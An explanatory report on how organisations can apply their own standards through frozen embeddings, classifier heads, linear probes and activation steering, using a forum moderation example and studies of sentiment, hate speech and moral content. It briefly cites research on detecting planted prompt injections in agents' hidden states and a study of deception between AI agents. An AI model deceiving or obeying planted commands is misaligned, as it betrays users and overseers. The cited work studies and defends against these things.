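# Can outside parties steer behavior using frozen embeddings they did not design?

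## Frozen embeddings and the ways an outside party can use them

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model produces to represent a text, an image or some other input. Software compares these lists to find documents that answer a search, recommend products or sort messages into categories. The model that produces embeddings is called an encoder. Training a good one takes a lot of data and computing power, so many organizations use an encoder that someone else trained. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern across the AI industry, where organizations that once built a predictive model from end to end now assemble products from other organizations' models, datasets and services.

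The provider is the organization that trained the encoder and decides on its design, access and lifetime. An outside party is anyone who builds on the encoder without having designed it. Outside parties often use the encoder frozen, meaning they leave its weights (the internal numbers set by training) unchanged. They may still have firm ideas about what the finished system should favor. A newspaper, a hospital and a hobby forum would each want different things ranked first, blocked or rewarded, and representations built for general use may not be able to serve all of them. "Values" here means any standard of judgment that the outside party can express in labeled examples.

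Suppose a forum on local politics has 2,000 posts that its moderators have labeled by their own standard of respectful disagreement. They allow swearing and flat contradiction but not mockery of a person, even in courteous language. A general-purpose toxicity filter might well flag the swearing and miss the courteous mockery. The forum wants software that applies its own standard to new posts, but it can't train an encoder.

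### From a post to a vector

A text encoder first splits a post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers). Successive layers then mix information between the tokens, so that the vector for "right" in "you're right" comes to differ from the one in "turn right". Finally, the encoder reduces these vectors to one, commonly by averaging them or keeping the last one. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* gives the final vector's length as 1,536 numbers for the company's smaller current model and 3,072 for the larger. The length is the same whether the input is one word or about ten pages.

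An embedding carries information through its position relative to other embeddings, which training determines. Its individual numbers rarely mean anything to a reader. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) describes a typical recipe, which starts from 51 million pairs of a query and its proper target. Contrastive learning adjusts the encoder's weights so that the two members of a pair end up close together and mismatched items end up far apart. The choice of pairs therefore determines which items count as alike. Two posts about the same parking rule, one gracious and one sneering, may have very close embeddings because, for most searches, they are about the same thing.

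The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the lengths of the vectors, so only their direction matters. With two numbers instead of 3,072, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0. OpenAI scales all its embeddings to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the squared straight-line distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b). Ranking by distance therefore gives the same order as ranking by cosine.

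Cosine similarity alone is enough to build a crude classifier. The forum could embed the phrases "respectful post" and "disrespectful post" and assign each new post to whichever phrase is closer. OpenAI's guide classifies product reviews this way, using the words "positive" and "negative". The method needs no labels, but the meaning of "respectful" then depends entirely on the encoder. To apply the moderators' meaning instead, the forum has to use its 2,000 labels to train a head, a small model that takes the frozen embedding as input.

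An example in the same guide shows some of what a head can do. A standard statistical model is trained to predict star ratings from the embeddings of 800 food reviews. On 200 reviews held back for testing, its predictions miss by 0.39 stars on average. That number is hard to judge because the guide doesn't give the error from guessing the same rating every time. A classifier trained on the same embeddings recognizes one-star and five-star reviews much better than those in between. This second result matters more for the forum, because moderators seldom need help with the extremes.

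### Activations inside a language model

An embedding is an encoder's final output. Activations are the numbers inside a model at one of its layers while it processes an input, and outside parties ordinarily don't see them. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, index activations by layer, model component and token position. A language model with 60 layers produces 12,000 vectors for a 200-token post, counting only one vector per layer and token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe these vectors as rich in information about the model's computation but hard for people to interpret as raw numbers.

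Someone who runs the model can read them with a few lines of code. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) studies whether a model's activations show that an attacker has planted commands in the material an AI agent reads. The procedure runs the model on the whole input, stops before the first word of the reply, and copies the activation vector h at one layer and one token position. A linear probe then computes a weighted sum, z = w · h + b, and converts z into a probability. The forum could do the same with its posts, and could try each layer to see where respect is easiest to read.

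The larger difference between activations and output embeddings is that only activations affect what the model does next. A language model computes its next word from its activations, so changing them partway through changes what it writes. An output embedding has already left the encoder, so if the forum rotates it, shortens it or deletes parts of it, only the forum's own later calculations are affected.

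### Three levels of access

How much of this an outside party can do depends on what the provider hands over.

| Access | What the outside party receives | What it can build on that model |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Written replies | Prompts, and filters on the replies; neither heads nor steering vectors |
| Output embeddings through an API | One vector per input, sometimes several | Classifiers, rankings, reward models, erasure of a chosen attribute |
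| Open weights | The model itself | All of these, plus probes on activations and steering vectors |

If the forum receives only text from the chatbot, it can put its rules in a prompt and ask for a verdict on each post, but it can't train anything on the chatbot's internal representations. It could run the chatbot's replies through another company's encoder and train a head on the output, but that head would use the second company's representations.

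Several large providers keep their encoders private and sell embeddings through an API (application programming interface), a service that the customer's software calls over the network. Xie names Google, Amazon and ByteDance as companies that offer their leading multimodal embedding models only through proprietary APIs. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* page lists a price of $0.13 per million tokens, so embedding the forum's 2,000 posts, at 200 tokens each, would cost about five cents. Google's current model, described in *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026), maps text, images, video, audio and documents into one space.

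Customers can adjust a few settings in these services. Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* documentation describes task instructions, such as one for code retrieval, that tailor the embedding to a stated purpose. Microsoft's new model can return a separate vector for each token as well as one for the whole input, so a scanned page may come back as 1,250 vectors of 1,024 numbers each (Modi, 2026, *Simplify AI retrieval with embedding generation using Microsoft-Embedding-1*). This gives a head more input, but the customer still receives only outputs in a form Microsoft chose and cannot access the model's internals. Cohere's *Embed 5* announcement describes private deployments for customers who want to run the encoder in their own environment, though this does not by itself let them inspect the model.

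With open weights, the outside party downloads the model and runs it on its own machines. Xie lists Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA as providers of leading open-weight embedding models. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) documents NVIDIA's latest family, whose licenses permit commercial use. Google keeps its leading encoder behind an API but also publishes a small open one, described in *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026). An outside party loses little measured quality by choosing open weights. The 9-billion-parameter OpenEmbed model beats the published results of Google's, Amazon's and Voyage's APIs on two benchmarks of image and document retrieval. Those benchmarks test whether an encoder finds the right page, so a forum that cares about tone would have to run its own comparison.

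Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also retrain it, but then the model is no longer frozen. Wehner and colleagues give reasons to change the activations instead of the weights: it can take less compute, it needs fewer examples, and the user can switch the intervention on or off for each request. Steering requires an open model that generates text. An open encoder's activations can be read too, but it outputs only an embedding.

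### Closed models and their activations

As of early December 2026, no large provider of a closed language model appears to let ordinary customers read or edit its activations. *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of deception in a game between AI agents, reports that hosted services do not expose hidden states token by token, so researchers cannot run a steered model through them. The experimenters instead rented a graphics processor, loaded the open model Qwen3.6-27B and applied their intervention at layer 32. They ran the agents that needed no intervention through an ordinary commercial service.

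Shiller's post *LLM Introspection* (2026) describes the same barrier. It reviews experiments that inject a concept into a model's activations and then ask the model whether it notices anything. Shiller concludes that nobody outside the leading companies can directly test the models most likely to have this ability, and works with open ones. Researchers at Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, were able to translate activations of the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 into plain language during a safety audit, but the trained translators they released are for open models.

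A developer can make exceptions by inviting outside parties in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announced that four outside organizations would examine the company's models and safeguards. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, is to analyze model internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and remarks that it looks a lot like contract work. A forum could not sign up for this program, and an assessor has no mandate to install its own values.

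The obstacle does not seem to be technical. Goodfire earlier built Ember, a hosted service that let developers adjust the internal features of a model someone else was running. The model was Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta had already published, but a closed provider could offer something similar if it wanted to.

### Whose behavior changes

An outside party that uses output embeddings steers its own system. The forum can use a head to move respectful posts up the page, hold doubtful ones for a moderator, or award points to members who argue well. The encoder doesn't change, so the forum and every other customer still get the same vector for a sneering post as before.

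Write access to activations lets an outside party steer the copy of the provider's model that it runs. The standard technique is to add a steering vector, a fixed direction, to the activations while the model is running. Ramp Labs, part of a company that sells expense-management software, describes steering a model toward expense management. When asked about the weather, the model said that fluctuating temperatures are a lot like fluctuating reimbursement cycles. The steering changed the text the model generated, without a filter between the model and the reader.

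Some uses of embeddings are easily mistaken for steering. The forum might ask a closed chatbot for ten draft replies, score them with its own head, and post the most respectful one. The chatbot would seem more respectful to readers, but it would not have changed, and if all ten drafts were condescending, the forum could only post the least bad. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), an IBM toolkit, makes a related distinction by listing methods that change a model's activations separately from methods that change how its output is generated. A more powerful option is to use the head's scores as a reward to train a second model, but the forum would have to control that model's training.

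### What "reliably" has to mean

A demonstration on a few well-chosen posts is weak evidence of control. To count as reliable, a method should work on new cases and under distribution shift, leave other values as intended, and keep working after the provider makes a change.

The first test should use new cases because a head can easily memorize the old ones. A linear probe on 3,072 numbers has more adjustable weights than the forum has posts, so it could almost certainly fit all 2,000 labels even if the moderators had assigned them by coin toss. The forum should therefore hold back, say, 400 posts from training and score the head on those. A common score is AUROC, the chance that the head ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the 400 posts contain 300 respectful and 100 disrespectful ones, they form 30,000 pairs, and a head that orders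 27,000 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.9. Even with that score, if 100 of 10,000 new posts were disrespectful, the head might catch 70 of them and wrongly flag 990 respectful posts.

Held-back posts still come from the same months and the same members as the training posts. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a head was trained on and those it receives in use. An election, an influx of teenagers, a new insult, or members who have worked out what the filter blocks can cause this. Wehner and colleagues list robustness to unfamiliar inputs among the things that must improve before steering is usable in practice.

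Side effects need a separate test. If most of the disrespectful examples come from threads about one housing project, the head may learn to penalize mentions of the project and so rank one side's posts lower. A steered chatbot might become more courteous but less willing to correct a mistake. Wehner and colleagues find that steering tends not to damage a model's general abilities badly, but they list preserving performance and handling several concepts at once among the open problems.

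Finally, the provider can alter or retire the encoder. Google, for example, scheduled two older embedding models to shut down in August 2025 and January 2026 (Choi, 2025, *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API*). A head trained on one encoder's embeddings generally produces nonsense on another's, even when the embeddings are the same length. Hopkins and colleagues formally define the worst case, in which control is "dispersed" because an upstream change has altered behavior in a way that no downstream adjustment can reverse. Providers can avoid some of this damage, as NVIDIA did when it added images to its Nemotron encoder while preserving the text embeddings. A forum that runs open weights on its own machines can keep the old version.

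## What value information embeddings keep, weaken or lose

If two posts get the same embedding, every head gives them the same score, no matter how many labels the forum collects. So whether an outside party can impose its values depends on which differences between posts the embeddings preserve, and on how easily a head or a similarity search can use them.

### What no head can recover

Information theory states the limit as an inequality. Write Y for the moderators' verdict on a post, X for the post and Z for its embedding. The encoder computes Z from X alone, so Z adds nothing about Y for someone who already has X. The data processing inequality then guarantees that

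I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A head computes its score from Z, so the same argument applies a second time, and the score cannot carry more information about the verdict than the embedding does. Training labels help a head read the vectors, but they can't restore a difference that the vectors lack.

Some encoders in use lose information this way. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues, 2026) tested six open encoders. The smallest, potion, averages the embeddings of individual tokens. An average ignores order, so "You are wrong, not stupid" and "You are stupid, not wrong" get the same vector. The forum allows the first sentence and forbids the second, but no head trained on potion's output could tell them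 apart.

A head can't be fully accurate when approved and disapproved posts share vectors. Suppose 20% of posts fall on vectors that the two groups share equally, and a head can separate the rest perfectly. The best head gets that 80% right and half of the shared 20%, for an accuracy of 90%. If 70% of the posts on each shared vector were approved, the best head would label them all approved and reach 80 + 14 = 94%. In general, the maximum accuracy is the average, over all vectors, of the larger of the approved and disapproved shares, weighted by the number of posts on each vector.

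AUROC has a different ceiling. In the 90% example, suppose that approved and disapproved posts are equally common overall. The head can correctly rank a random pair of one approved and one disapproved post unless both have shared vectors. This happens 4% of the time, and the head still gets half of those pairs right by chance, so the best possible AUROC is 0.98. Two valid measures of the same head can therefore give quite different scores, which matters for some of the evidence below.

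Most encoders are less crude than potion and rarely give two different posts exactly the same 3,072 numbers. The information may survive but be too weak or too mixed with other information for a head to learn from 2,000 labels, so a failed probe does not prove that it is absent. A low ceiling can also result from information missing from the post itself. If two old friends tease each other, the moderators may approve because they know the friends' history, which the post does not include. The forum could get around either problem by giving the head additional input, such as the previous posts in the thread or a second encoder's output.

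### Three states of value information

Similarity search and trained heads use an embedding differently, so a value can be available to one and nearly invisible to the other.

| State of the value | A trained head on new posts | Cosine similarity | Consequence for the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No better than guessing | No separation | It needs other inputs or another encoder |
| Decodable but weak in similarity | Separates the cases | Barely separates them | A head can work; plain search and clustering mostly ignore the value |
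| Strong in both | Separates the cases | Separates them | Search by example works without labels |

The second row matters most in practice because many products use cosine similarity directly, without training a head, to fetch a query's nearest neighbors, group similar items or delete near-duplicates.

### Why opposite verdicts land close together

Contrastive training explains much of this. In its usual form, the encoder receives a query q, its proper target d⁺ and a batch of other items, and training lowers the loss

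−log [ exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, d)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the whole batch and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls when q moves closer to its target than to everything else.

Suppose a training pair matches a query asking for opinions of a film with the review "This film is superb". Most other items in the batch are about recipes, football or tax law, so the encoder can lower the loss a great deal by learning to distinguish films from those topics, but hardly at all by learning to distinguish "superb" from "dreadful". If another pair matches a similar query with "This film is dreadful", training pulls both reviews toward nearly the same point. Moghadasi (2026) gives essentially this explanation in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, arguing that a topical objective treats the two sentences as a near-perfect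 match because they share syntax, topic and register and differ in only one word. The explanation is plausible, but Moghadasi did not test it by training encoders on different pairs.

Negating a sentence can also change its embedding very little. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have high cosine similarity, and that encoders also respond weakly to antonyms. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants that "may be available". Its similarity to a version that says "may very well be available" is 0.96, which rises to 0.98 when one of the two is negated.

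Embeddings do carry information about the word "not", but the similarity score makes poor use of it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines encoders that place images and text in one space, and subtracts the embedding of a concept from the embedding of its negation. The difference is 31% as long as a whole embedding and points in a similar direction for different concepts (average cosine 0.62).

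Results for sound are less encouraging. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) studies two families of encoders that match text to audio. In both, a negated query was at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase of itself. The embeddings also kept more information about which sounds a query mentioned than about which of those sounds it excluded. An encoder of posts with the same weakness would have trouble distinguishing "I don't think you're a fool, but the plan is foolish" from a sentence that insults the person but not the plan.

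### Sentiment in eleven encoders

Moghadasi's study has the broadest measurements of a value-like attribute, sentiment, that can be recovered with trained heads but mostly not with similarity scores. It covers eleven frozen encoders released between 2021 and 2026, with about 22 million to 4 billion parameters. The texts are film review sentences labeled positive or negative, from two standard datasets, SST-2 and MR. For each dataset, Moghadasi trained a linear probe on 4,000 sentences and tested it on 872 others for SST-2 and 1,066 for MR.

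On SST-2, the probes' accuracy ranged from 77.4% for MiniLM, the oldest encoder, to 91.3% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the largest. Over both datasets, the average cosine similarity between sentences was 0.003 to 0.064 higher when they had the same label than when they had opposite labels. Moghadasi also ranked all other sentences by their similarity to a given one and measured how near the top those with the same sentiment were. The score, mean average precision (MAP), is 100 for a perfect ranking and about 50 for a random one when the two labels are equally common. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which had the most accurate probe, scored 64.3.

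A toy embedding shows how both results can hold at once. Every vector has length 1, and one of its numbers is +0.2 for a positive sentence and −0.2 for a negative one. That number accounts for 4% of the squared length, and topic accounts for the rest. Two sentences on the same topic with opposite sentiment have a cosine similarity of 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92, while two with the same sentiment on unrelated topics have a similarity of 0 + 0.04 = 0.04. Cosine search therefore ranks sentences almost entirely by topic. A linear probe can still classify the sentiment of every sentence correctly by putting all its weight on the one number that carries it.

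Real encoders resemble the toy example. Moghadasi measured the share of the embeddings' total variance that lay along the line between the average positive and average negative embeddings. It was 2.4% for MiniLM, 4.3% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, 6.6% for Microsoft's Harrier-0.6B and 6.7% for E5-large.

The study concludes that five years of progress brought essentially no improvement in how embedding geometry represents sentiment. However, its retrieval scores on SST-2 did improve, though not steadily. MiniLM (2021) scored 54.8, Arctic-large (2024) scored 54.4, and Harrier-0.6B (2026) scored 73.6. Cosine margins are also hard to compare across encoders. Some encoders crowd all their vectors into a narrow cone, which shrinks every margin, and Moghadasi warns that equal margins in two encoders need not mean the same thing. E5-large, for example, has a smaller margin than Qwen3-Embedding-4B but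 a much better retrieval score.

Older encoders provide separate evidence that the closeness of two embeddings is a poor guide to their content. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) computed embeddings of the same sentences in different ways, such as by averaging the token vectors or taking the vector of a special token meant to stand for the whole sentence. In two of the four models, these versions were almost at right angles, yet probes trained on them did about equally well on a benchmark of 216 language tasks. In RoBERTa, the versions were close together but performed very differently. They conclude that linguistic information sits in weighted combinations of an embedding's numbers, which cosine similarity doesn't capture.

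Customers can try to fix the problem by changing a provider's task settings. Moghadasi tested this with Jina-v5-small, which has one mode for retrieval and another for classification. Switching to classification mode raised MAP on SST-2 from 63.2 to 73.8 without requiring labels, but probe accuracy fell slightly, from 86.2% to 83.9%.

### Repairing similarity with a small head

Training with labels helps more. Moghadasi's repair head is a small neural network that turns a frozen embedding into a new vector of 128 numbers. Its training again uses a contrastive loss, but the pairs now come from the labels, to bring sentences with the same sentiment close together whatever their topic. With 4,000 labeled sentences, training took seconds on an ordinary processor.

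The head raised the MAP of Jina-v5-small in retrieval mode to 85.1, a gain about twice as large as that from switching modes. Qwen3-Embedding-4B rose from 64.3 to 90.3, and the much smaller Harrier-0.6B from 73.6 to 91.8. The share of variance along the sentiment line rose to between 85.5% and 96.7%. An organization that has already embedded a large archive can apply such a head to the stored vectors without embedding anything again.

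The head also raised the accuracy of linear probes by 1.4 to 5.8 points for every encoder except MiniLM. The data processing inequality still holds, since the head computes the new vectors from the old ones and cannot add information. Accuracy rose because a linear probe had not extracted everything in the original embedding, and the nonlinear head rearranged some of the remainder into a form the probe could use.

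The repair makes the embeddings worse at capturing general similarity. STS-B tests how well cosine similarity matches human ratings of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Three encoders scored between 82.0 and 87.7 on it before the repair and between 42.4 and 47.0 after, a loss of 38 to 41 points. Joining the new vector to the original one reduced the loss to between 2.4 and 12 points. The forum would probably want the joined version or two separate indexes, since members still need to be able to search for the parking rule.

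Moghadasi trained the repair only for sentiment, so how well it works for other values is unknown. Moghadasi also did not test simpler alternatives, such as stretching the embedding along the direction a linear probe finds, which might do nearly as well.

### Are hate speech and offensiveness missing?

Sentiment is an easy attribute. Moghadasi also tested nine other attributes or variants, using three encoders for the margins and Harrier-0.6B for the probes. "Lift" in the table is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

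| Attribute | Lift, in points | Cosine margin |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of news story | +62.9 | 0.043 |
| Subjectivity | +42.8 | 0.050 |
| Emotion, six kinds | +35.6 | 0.015 |
| Emotion in tweets | +33.4 | 0.023 |
| Stance on climate | +10.7 | 0.026 |
| Sentiment of tweets | +9.7 | 0.008 |
| Irony | +4.6 | 0.002 |
| Offensiveness | +0.3 | −0.004 |
| Hate speech | −1.6 | 0.003 |

A small margin in the last column doesn't by itself show that search can't detect an attribute. Topic, in the first row, also has a tiny margin, even though it is what contrastive training rewards most. The panel has no retrieval scores to settle whether search can detect these attributes.

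Moghadasi calls offensiveness and hate speech, the bottom two rows, "representational absences", meaning that the encoder did not keep them. If that were right, a forum could not use any head to enforce a rule against either.

When one class is much more common, low lift is weak evidence that an embedding lacks the relevant information. Suppose 270 of 1,000 posts are hateful. Approving everything is then 73% accurate. A head gives 300 posts a high score, and 140 of those are hateful. Since most of the 300 are still harmless, the most accurate policy is to approve them too, so the head adds no accuracy and its lift is zero. But a moderator who reads only those 300 posts will find 140 hateful ones, compared with 81 on average in a random 300. The head's AUROC is about 0.65.

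Something similar happened in the study by Vaičiukynas and colleagues. Of the 360,493 comments in their English dataset, 27% are hateful or offensive, so labeling every comment as neither would be 73.0% accurate. A head trained on potion's embeddings was 70.1% accurate, which would make hate speech undecodable by Moghadasi's measure, yet its AUROC was 0.777. The best encoder, E5, reached an AUROC of 0.859. The comparison with Moghadasi is inexact because these heads were boosted decision trees, which can find patterns that a linear probe misses, and because the researchers set the cutoff to equalize the error rates of the two classes, not to maximize accuracy. Still, an AUROC of 0.859 would not be possible if E5's embeddings held no information about hate speech.

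Linear heads can detect such content too. *Fermi at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Indurthi, Syed and colleagues, 2019) used the same tweets that later became the hate speech data in Moghadasi's panel. Logistic regression on frozen embeddings from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder was 70.6% accurate on the development set, compared with about 57% for always guessing the same label. Since a 2018 encoder kept this information, a 2026 encoder probably does too.

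The choice of test tweets may explain the discrepancy. Moghadasi took the data from the collection described in *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020), where the hate speech test set comes from a different period than the validation set. Barbieri and colleagues retrained a whole language model, RoBERTa, for the task. Its macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each of the two classes and averages them, was 76.5 on the validation tweets and 46.6 on the test tweets. Moghadasi doesn't say which set the panel used. If it was the test set, the −1.6 may reflect the change of period more than any information the encoder lost.

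That can't account for offensiveness, where RoBERTa did slightly better on the test tweets (79.5) than on the validation tweets (77.1). Unbalanced classes are the more likely reason there. Because retraining changes the encoder, RoBERTa's result shows that the tweets contain the information, but not that Harrier's embeddings do.

Hate speech and toxicity look decodable from frozen embeddings, though with only moderate success in English. Results vary with the data, and the best AUROC in the study by Vaičiukynas and colleagues was 0.887 for Lithuanian and 0.978 for Russian. The English set merges many collections whose annotators may have applied different criteria, and inconsistent labels limit how well any head can perform. Heads can also learn local standards. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a moderation system for Singapore's mix of languages whose head has only 0.85 million parameters.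 In a pilot test on 31,000 sentences of Singlish, the local variety of English, the system matched a retrained model with 8 billion parameters.

Potion ignores word order and still ranks hate speech fairly well (0.777), so a good part of the signal must be vocabulary. That result may not carry over to courteous mockery, which uses ordinary words. None of these datasets isolates courteous mockery, so the forum would have to use its own labels to test how well embeddings detect it.

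### Moral content

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) reported a "moral direction" in sentence embeddings from BERT, an early language model. To find it, they embedded questions such as "Should I lie?" for a selection of good, bad and neutral verbs, then used principal component analysis to identify the direction along which these embeddings varied most. They scored new phrases by multiplying each phrase's embedding by that direction. "Killing people" scored −1 and "greeting my friend" scored 0.8.

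BERT's scores agreed closely with people's answers to the same questions. The correlation was 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 people recruited online. The method also handled context in some cases, giving "killing time" a positive score. On 966 pairs of statements in which a small change altered the morality, such as shooting at a paper target or at a person, it scored the acceptable one higher 84.16% of the time.

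An outside party can learn more from the misses. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, the same as stealing, although the students were evenly split and the online group strongly approved. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1. The direction reflects the texts BERT learned from, mainly English books and Wikipedia, and an outside party such as a butchers' association has no setting it could change to correct it.

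The direction also depended a good deal on which verbs the researchers chose. When they picked verbs at random, the correlation with human judgments dropped to moderate or disappeared. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, they found no clear single direction. So the study is good evidence that BERT's embeddings contained moral information, but weaker evidence that they had a built-in moral axis that anyone could use.

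More recent work examines activations instead of finished embeddings. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied three open models using six categories, including care, fairness and loyalty, from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment. For each category, a linear probe learned to tell moral sentences from neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. Every probe in the two smaller models reached 100% accuracy at some layer. But the held-out sets had only 8 to 16 examples, and even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

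The directions of the six moral probes had an average cosine similarity of about 0.26, against 0.013 for six probes of non-moral properties such as tense and topic. The model seems to represent something common to all moral content while keeping the categories apart. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the common part could be emotion.

These probes detect that a sentence is about a moral matter, but they were not used to judge whether the act was right. In one test scenario, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Probes recognized such scenarios as moral conflicts with 94.2% average accuracy, though the test sets were very small. A hospital would also want to know whether the model's activations distinguish nurses the hospital would defend from those it would discipline. A probe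 trained on the hospital's own verdicts might show whether they do, but it could also learn a shortcut, such as the word "unapproved".

### Sets that no query can retrieve

Similarity search alone may be unable to use some of the information an embedding keeps, because vectors of a fixed length can't support every selection of results. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) work out how many dimensions (numbers per vector) a system needs if every set of k items out of n must be retrievable by some query.

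Say that a query retrieves a set if every item in it scores higher than every item outside it, by at least 2γ. For any two different sets, some post i belongs only to the first and some post j only to the second. The first query must score i above j by 2γ, and the second must do the reverse. This is possible only if the two queries are themselves at least 2γ apart. Each set therefore needs its own ball of radius γ around its query, no two balls overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in d dimensions gives

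C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and so d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

With γ = 0.1, which the researchers consider roughly typical, retrieving any 100 of 10,000 posts requires at least 233 dimensions. Retrieving any 1,000 of a million requires at least 3,296, more than the 3,072 in OpenAI's larger model. The number actually needed is higher. When Weller and colleagues let a computer adjust the vectors freely to fit the test, ignoring language, retrieving any 2 of 100 items took more than 18 dimensions, although the formula's minimum is only 4.

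They then built a deliberately simple test with 50,000 short descriptions of what various people like and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?" Each query has two right answers, drawn from a group of 46 descriptions that are paired in nearly every possible way. Leading encoders struggled to place even 20% of the right answers among their first 100 results. When they searched only the 46 descriptions, the best encoder still placed fewer than 60% of the right answers in its top two results. The number of dimensions can't be the whole reason, because freely adjusted vectors solved the small version with 12 dimensions, and the encoders had 1,024 or more.

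The bound also applies to linear heads, because a linear head ranks posts by a weighted sum, as a query does. A head with hidden layers can avoid the bound as long as the posts have different vectors. The forum only needs to select the set of posts its moderators would choose, and the theorem shows that some sets can't be selected this way, but not which ones. A standard that follows patterns already in the encoder may be easy to apply, while one with many exceptions and combined conditions is more likely to be difficult.

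Where embedding search fails, a slower model can read the candidates directly. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 queries at once, and it answered every query correctly. The forum could use embeddings to narrow a million posts to a few hundred and then have a language model judge those, but the language model could not recover posts that the embedding search missed.

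## Classifiers and probes trained on frozen embeddings

Similarity search ranks posts by a measure that the provider's training fixed. A classifier head fits its own weights to the moderators' decisions, so it can use information that cosine similarity nearly ignores. The standard choice is logistic regression, a form of linear probe.

### Training a logistic head

The forum first turns each verdict into a label y, which is 1 for posts the moderators would hold back and 0 for posts they would publish. It then sends the 2,000 posts to the encoder and stores the vectors it returns. Setting aside 400 posts for testing leaves 1,600 pairs of a vector x and a label y for training.

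The head has one weight for each number in the embedding, plus a constant b, the intercept. With OpenAI's larger model, that makes 3,073 adjustable numbers. For each post the head computes

z = w · x + b, and then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where p is the estimated probability that the moderators would hold the post back. A z of 0 gives a p of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88.

Training reduces a measure of how wrong these probabilities are, usually cross-entropy loss. This loss is −log p for a post labeled 1 and −log(1 − p) for a post labeled 0. When p is 0.88, the loss is 0.13 if the moderators held the post back but 2.1 if they published it, so confident mistakes add a lot to the total. The computer repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the total loss. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, make 1,000 passes over their training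 data this way. Because the forum runs the encoder only once per post and stores the vectors, training on them takes seconds.

Regularization makes the head less likely to memorize its training posts by adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss. The penalty grows with the square of the weights, so training produces large weights only where they reduce the loss a lot. The forum can try several values of λ and keep the one that works best on a slice of the training posts.

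Finally, the forum needs a threshold for p. If wrongly holding a post is five times as bad as publishing a disrespectful one, it should hold a post only when p exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. That rule assumes p is an accurate probability, and often it isn't. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) found that the raw scores of its probes were severely miscalibrated. It is safer to choose the threshold by counting the mistakes each one produces on labeled posts not used in training. Kramár and colleagues do this with a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, giving false alarms the most weight, and then test the chosen threshold on different kinds of data.

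### How many labels a head needs

A few hundred labels can be enough to train a classifier on frozen embeddings. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) had only 189 labels for sorting public comments about where Germany should store nuclear waste into 14 categories. Logistic regression on frozen sentence embeddings was more accurate than every language model they prompted, including three with at least 70 billion parameters. The language models got instructions but no examples, so the comparison shows how much the 189 labels helped.

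Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, trained heads on a language model's activations with as few as 64 labeled prompts per concept. Moghadasi's ordinary probes needed 50 to 100 labels per class for sentiment. According to *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026), Pecher and colleagues found in 2025 that small trained models need about 100 labels on average to match a prompted language model, but sometimes thousands when there are only two classes.

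The total number of posts can also be misleading. If only 40 of the forum's 2,000 posts are courteous mockery, the forum has only 40 examples for the rule it cares about most.

### How the encoder extends the moderators' judgments

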